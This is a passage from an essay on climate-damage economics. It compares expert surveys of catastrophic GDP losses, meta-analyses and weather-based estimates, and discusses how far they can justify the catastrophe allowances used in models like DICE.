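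These figures leave out the fat-tailed distributions, which often gave losses above 80 per cent of output at 3 °C. DICE then produced absurd saving rates or no solution. Howard and Sylvan regard this as possible support for Weitzman's dismal theorem. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked the respondents for a maximum loss, so the shape of the curve determined the largest losses.

### The same authors ask differently

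Howard and Sylvan ran a second survey of economists in February 2021, and 738 of the 2,169 they invited took part (*Gauging Economic Consensus on Climate Change*, 2021). They dropped the question about a 25 per cent loss and instead described one path of warming and asked for a low, middle and high estimate of the damage at four dates. The high estimate is a loss with only a 5 per cent chance of anything worse.

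The table shows the answers for the last three dates, as percentages of world output, after Howard and Sylvan removed the most extreme answers. The last two columns give the chance of losing at least 25 per cent, calculated here by fitting a lognormal distribution to the middle and high estimates.

| Warming | Middle estimate, median | High estimate, median | Middle estimate, mean | High estimate, mean | Chance of a 25% loss, from medians (%) | Chance of a 25% loss, from means (%) |
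|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 °C in 2075 | 5 | 10 | 8.5 | 17.4 | under 0.01 | 0.7 |
| 5 °C in 2130 | 10 | 22 | 16.1 | 31.0 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 °C in 2220 | 20 | 40 | 25.2 | 45.1 | 30 | 51 |

At 3 °C, the implied chance is lower than in DICE-99, which assumed 1.2 per cent at 2.5 °C. The median answers imply a 3 per cent chance at 5 °C and 30 per cent at 7 °C, and DICE-99's 6.8 per cent at 6 °C lies between them. The calculation understates the average person's view, because a distribution fitted to averages doesn't reflect the most pessimistic answers. The high estimates for 3 °C had a mean of 17.4 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 points, so some people must have given a high estimate above 25 per cent, which implies more than a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

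The median respondent in 2015 saw a 10 per cent chance of losing a quarter of world income, compared with a 5 per cent chance of losing a tenth in the 2021 survey. Howard and Sylvan understate this difference when they describe the catastrophic risks as slightly lower than in 2015. Best guesses of ordinary damage hardly changed, with a median of 5.5 per cent in 2015 and 5 per cent in 2021, so most of the gap probably comes from the form of the question. People who give a probability for an event just described to them often pick a round number such as 5 or 10 per cent, and people who give a range usually make it too narrow. These economists' actual beliefs may lie between the two results, but the surveys can't show where.

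(An endnote in the 2021 report gives the 2015 probabilities as 9.2 per cent on average and 5 per cent at the median. The same report gives those two numbers as the trimmed estimates of lost output in 2015, so the endnote is probably a mistake.)

The median answer in 2021 for the loss at 7 °C was 20 per cent, whereas a quadratic through 5 per cent at 3 °C reaches 27, so the typical economist surveyed expects damage to rise less steeply than in DICE. Few can have had in mind anything like Weitzman's curve, which reaches a 50 per cent loss at 6 °C. Economists who had published on climate uncertainty, including tipping points and fat tails, gave a median of 30 per cent for 7 °C, compared with 15 for specialists in climate damage. Respondents also expected faster warming to do more damage, with a median loss of 6 per cent if the world reached 3 °C by 2050 and 4 per cent if it took until 2100.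 The DICE damage function does not depend on the speed of warming.

### Pindyck's survey

Pindyck wanted an alternative to models like DICE, so for *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2016) he asked experts directly about large losses. He searched for the most highly cited publications on climate change from the previous ten years and wrote to 6,833 of their authors. About 1,000 answered. He discarded roughly 400 sets of answers as incomplete or nonsensical and then removed outliers, which left 534 respondents, most of them climate scientists.

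Pindyck asked respondents for the probability that climate change would lower world GDP in 2066 by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent if governments took no further action. When he fitted three standard distributions to all the answers together, each gave about a 26 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent or more. That loss is smaller than the catastrophic loss in DICE-99 and need not be permanent. But 2066 is early, since the DICE-2016 baseline reaches 3 °C only around 2075, so his respondents were considerably more pessimistic than Nordhaus and Boyer.

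A fourth distribution, the Pareto, gave a chance of only 3 per cent. Pindyck (2018) left it out of the revised paper because it fitted the answers worse than the others. That is a sound reason, but none of the curves fits well, and the best explains about 38 per cent of the variation. They fit poorly because the answers differ so much. People's estimates of the most likely loss in 2066 ran from 2 to 30 per cent.

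The 157 economists put the most likely loss at 10 per cent on average and the 307 climate scientists put it at 12 per cent, a much smaller gap than in 1994. The 230 people who rated their confidence in their own probabilities at 3 or more out of 5 usually gave a lower probability to an extreme loss than the rest did, although their estimates of the most likely loss were no lower.

Pindyck used the answers to calculate an average cost per tonne, dividing the present value of avoiding every loss of 20 per cent or more by the emissions cuts that respondents thought this would take. The social cost of carbon in DICE is instead the cost of one more tonne. Pindyck's average was between $209 and $295 for the full group and between $108 and $138 for the confident respondents. When he also removed more outliers, the confident group's figure fell to between $67 and $86.

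Pindyck argues that the extreme outcomes drive the price. In his example, an imaginary expert sees a 5 per cent chance of losing 20 per cent of GDP and a 4 per cent chance of losing half. Those two outcomes make up about 60 per cent of the expected loss, though their combined probability is only 9 per cent. That share is close to the 68 per cent for catastrophe in the regional estimates of 2000, but Pindyck made up the numbers behind it for illustration.

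### How far to trust the answers

Two-thirds of the people Howard and Sylvan invited in 2015 did not reply, and far fewer answered the harder questions. In 2021 only about 13 per cent of those invited gave damage estimates, and Pindyck's final group was 8 per cent of the authors he contacted. Howard and Sylvan found no difference between early and late replies, which is mild evidence that people who never replied would have given similar answers. But this does not rule out the possibility that the most worried economists were the keenest to take part from the start.

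A publication record is also a loose test of expertise. Someone who had written about carbon market design could qualify for Howard and Sylvan's surveys, and a geologist could qualify for Pindyck's. The National Academies prefer small panels that estimate specific quantities, such as the probability of crossing a particular tipping point, and warned against asking experts to estimate total damage. Howard and Sylvan reply that small panels also have selection bias, and that citations and reputation do not predict how well someone forecasts.

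Their remedy is to test people with questions whose answers will soon be known, and give more weight to the other answers of those who do well. In 2021 they asked how far world GDP had fallen in 2020, and the median answer of 3 per cent was about right. But the International Monetary Fund had published an estimate days before the survey opened, so the question mostly tested whether people followed the news. This kind of test also can't show who is good at judging events that nobody has experienced.

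The respondents are not independent of the models, either. Pindyck accepts that some of them may have based their answers on models like DICE, and economists who know that Nordhaus puts the loss at 2 per cent will start from that number even if they think it too low. *Synthesis of Evidence Yields High Social Cost of Carbon*, a separate study, combines 1,823 published estimates from 147 studies with a survey of the same researchers who produced them. On the whole, they believe that the published values are too low.

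### Counting each estimate once

Another way to improve on DICE is to clean up the published estimates, as Peter Howard and the economist Thomas Sterner did in *Few and Not So Far Between* (2017). Their main criticism of earlier reviews was that they included duplicates, because the same team often publishes nearly the same number several times, or one team borrows another's. If one team reports a loss of 2 per cent in four papers and another reports 6 per cent in one, the plain average is 2.8 per cent, but the average of the two independent results is 4 per cent. Howard and Sterner dropped the duplicates, whereas Nordhaus and Moffat kept them with lower weights.

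Some studies include catastrophe and others don't, so an average of them all only partly includes it. Howard and Sterner also added a separate term to their regression for the studies that include it. At 3 °C of warming, the regression gives a loss of 7 to 8 per cent of output without catastrophe and 9 to 10 per cent with it. Catastrophe therefore adds about 2 percentage points, which is more than the 1.22 per cent in DICE-99 at the same temperature but only about a fifth of the total loss.

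The added 2 points are weaker evidence than they look. In Nordhaus and Moffat's similar collection, the estimates that included catastrophe came from DICE, RICE and PAGE, whose catastrophe estimates derive largely from the 1994 survey. Removing duplicates does not make the remaining estimates independent if they share a source.

As a sensitivity test, Barrage and Nordhaus replace their own estimate of a 3.1 per cent loss at 3 °C with Howard and Sterner's 9 per cent. In the working paper, this raises the 2020 social cost of carbon on the welfare-maximising path from $53 to $132, and the proportional increase is about the same in the final article. They keep the lower function for their main results. Caution about the 9 per cent figure is reasonable, because a few high estimates have a large influence on it once duplicates are removed. But the 3.1 per cent figure is no less vulnerable, since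 over half of it comes from a similar review of much the same literature.

### What past weather can show

Most of the newer evidence comes from statistics on weather and income. Economists compare each country's hot years with its cooler ones, using yearly figures from many countries, and apply the difference to the warming projected by climate models. Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel published the best-known such study in 2015. Howard and Sylvan read it as implying a loss of 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of output at only 1.2 °C of warming, compared with at most 0.7 per cent in DICE-2016. Other economists have repeated the analysis with different assumptions and found either no clear effect on growth or an effect only in poor countries.

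These studies cannot measure the effects of a catastrophe, for three reasons. First, the data contain none. Even if the chance of a global climate catastrophe had been 1 per cent in every year since the 1960s, the world would have had a better than even chance of escaping one. Second, a hot year is a small and temporary change, so researchers can learn little from it about a failed monsoon or higher sea levels. Third, to avoid confusing the effects of weather with those of recessions, most researchers remove whatever affects all countries in the same year, which would include a worldwide collapse. Keen and colleagues add that empirical damage estimates typically assume that no tipping point will occur before 2100.

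In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig addressed the third problem by studying the temperature of the whole planet, which varies from year to year because of events such as El Niño and volcanic eruptions. They estimate that a 1 °C rise lowers world GDP by about 12 per cent within several years, many times more than studies of national temperatures suggest. They attribute the difference to extreme weather, which follows global temperature more closely than local temperature. If the loss grew in proportion, 2.5 °C of warming would reduce output by about 30 per cent, as much as the catastrophe in DICE-99, but the loss would be gradual and nearly certain.

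The estimate is hard to check because global temperature gives only one observation a year, about sixty in all. Several of the warm years came close to oil crises and recessions. Bilal and Känzig try to adjust for these, but with so few data points a coincidence could still look like an effect of temperature. The global temperature swings they study are also mostly a fraction of a degree, so their figure for a full degree is an extrapolation.

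*Nature* retracted another high estimate in December 2025. The 2024 paper, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, reported that past emissions had already committed the world to a 19 per cent loss of income within about 26 years. Critics found that faulty data for Uzbekistan had distorted the results. Without those data, the projected loss for 2100 under high emissions fell from 62 to 23 per cent. The researchers' corrected estimate for mid-century is 17 per cent, close to the original, but they had to change the method as well as the data to get it. One small economy should not be able to change a global projection that much, which is a good reason to wait for replication before using any single estimate of this type in DICE.

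If the high estimates are right, ordinary damage of 20 or 30 per cent would make a separate 1 per cent allowance for catastrophe almost irrelevant to the carbon price. A collapse on top of that damage would still hurt people far more than it would in a rich, undamaged world.

### Is a rough number worse than none?

Pindyck doubts that such figures belong in a model. He argues that the damage functions in integrated assessment models have little basis in theory or data, and that a complex model "throws a curtain over our lack of knowledge". The equations look scientific, but their inputs are the opinion of one expert, the modeller. The models' estimates of the social cost of carbon range from about $10 to well over $200 a tonne and have hardly converged. He says the models have almost nothing to offer on catastrophe.

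A reader who sees the DICE-99 figure of 1.02 per cent of output might think it was measured. It is based on interviews, which nobody could guess from the two damage coefficients in the model's code.

Howard and Sylvan agree that the models rely too heavily on the opinions of a few people, but think that abandoning them "throws the baby out with the bath water". They argue that no expert can say what one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do over three centuries. That requires tracing its effects through the atmosphere, the temperature and the economy, which a model does consistently. They would keep the model and replace the modeller's opinions with those of a larger group. Pindyck accepts that experts can't estimate the effect of a single extra tonne, so he calculates an average price.

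His alternative also has assumptions that few readers would notice. He asked about losses in 2066 and 2150 and joined them with a curve:

loss in year t = z × (1 − e^(−βt))

z is the loss in the very long run and β is the speed at which the world approaches it. The respondents' average losses of 12 per cent in 2066 and 29 per cent in 2150 give a β of 0.0024 and a z of 106 per cent of GDP. A loss above 100 per cent is impossible, but the curve takes more than a thousand years to pass that level. More importantly, at his average discount rate about three-fifths of the present value of the losses falls after 2150, the last year he asked about, so the curve determines most of the price, as a quadratic does in DICE.

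A stronger reason than consistency for including a rough allowance for catastrophe is that leaving it out implies a probability of zero, which Hope rejected for PAGE and none of the surveys supports. An explicit guess can also be corrected. Anyone who prefers the 2015 median to the probability in DICE-99 can replace 1.2 per cent with 10 per cent, which raises what people would pay to avoid the risk of a 25 per cent loss from 0.5 to 4.2 per cent of income. Pindyck's warning still applies to how modellers present the result, because survey answers this far apart don't justify two decimal places.
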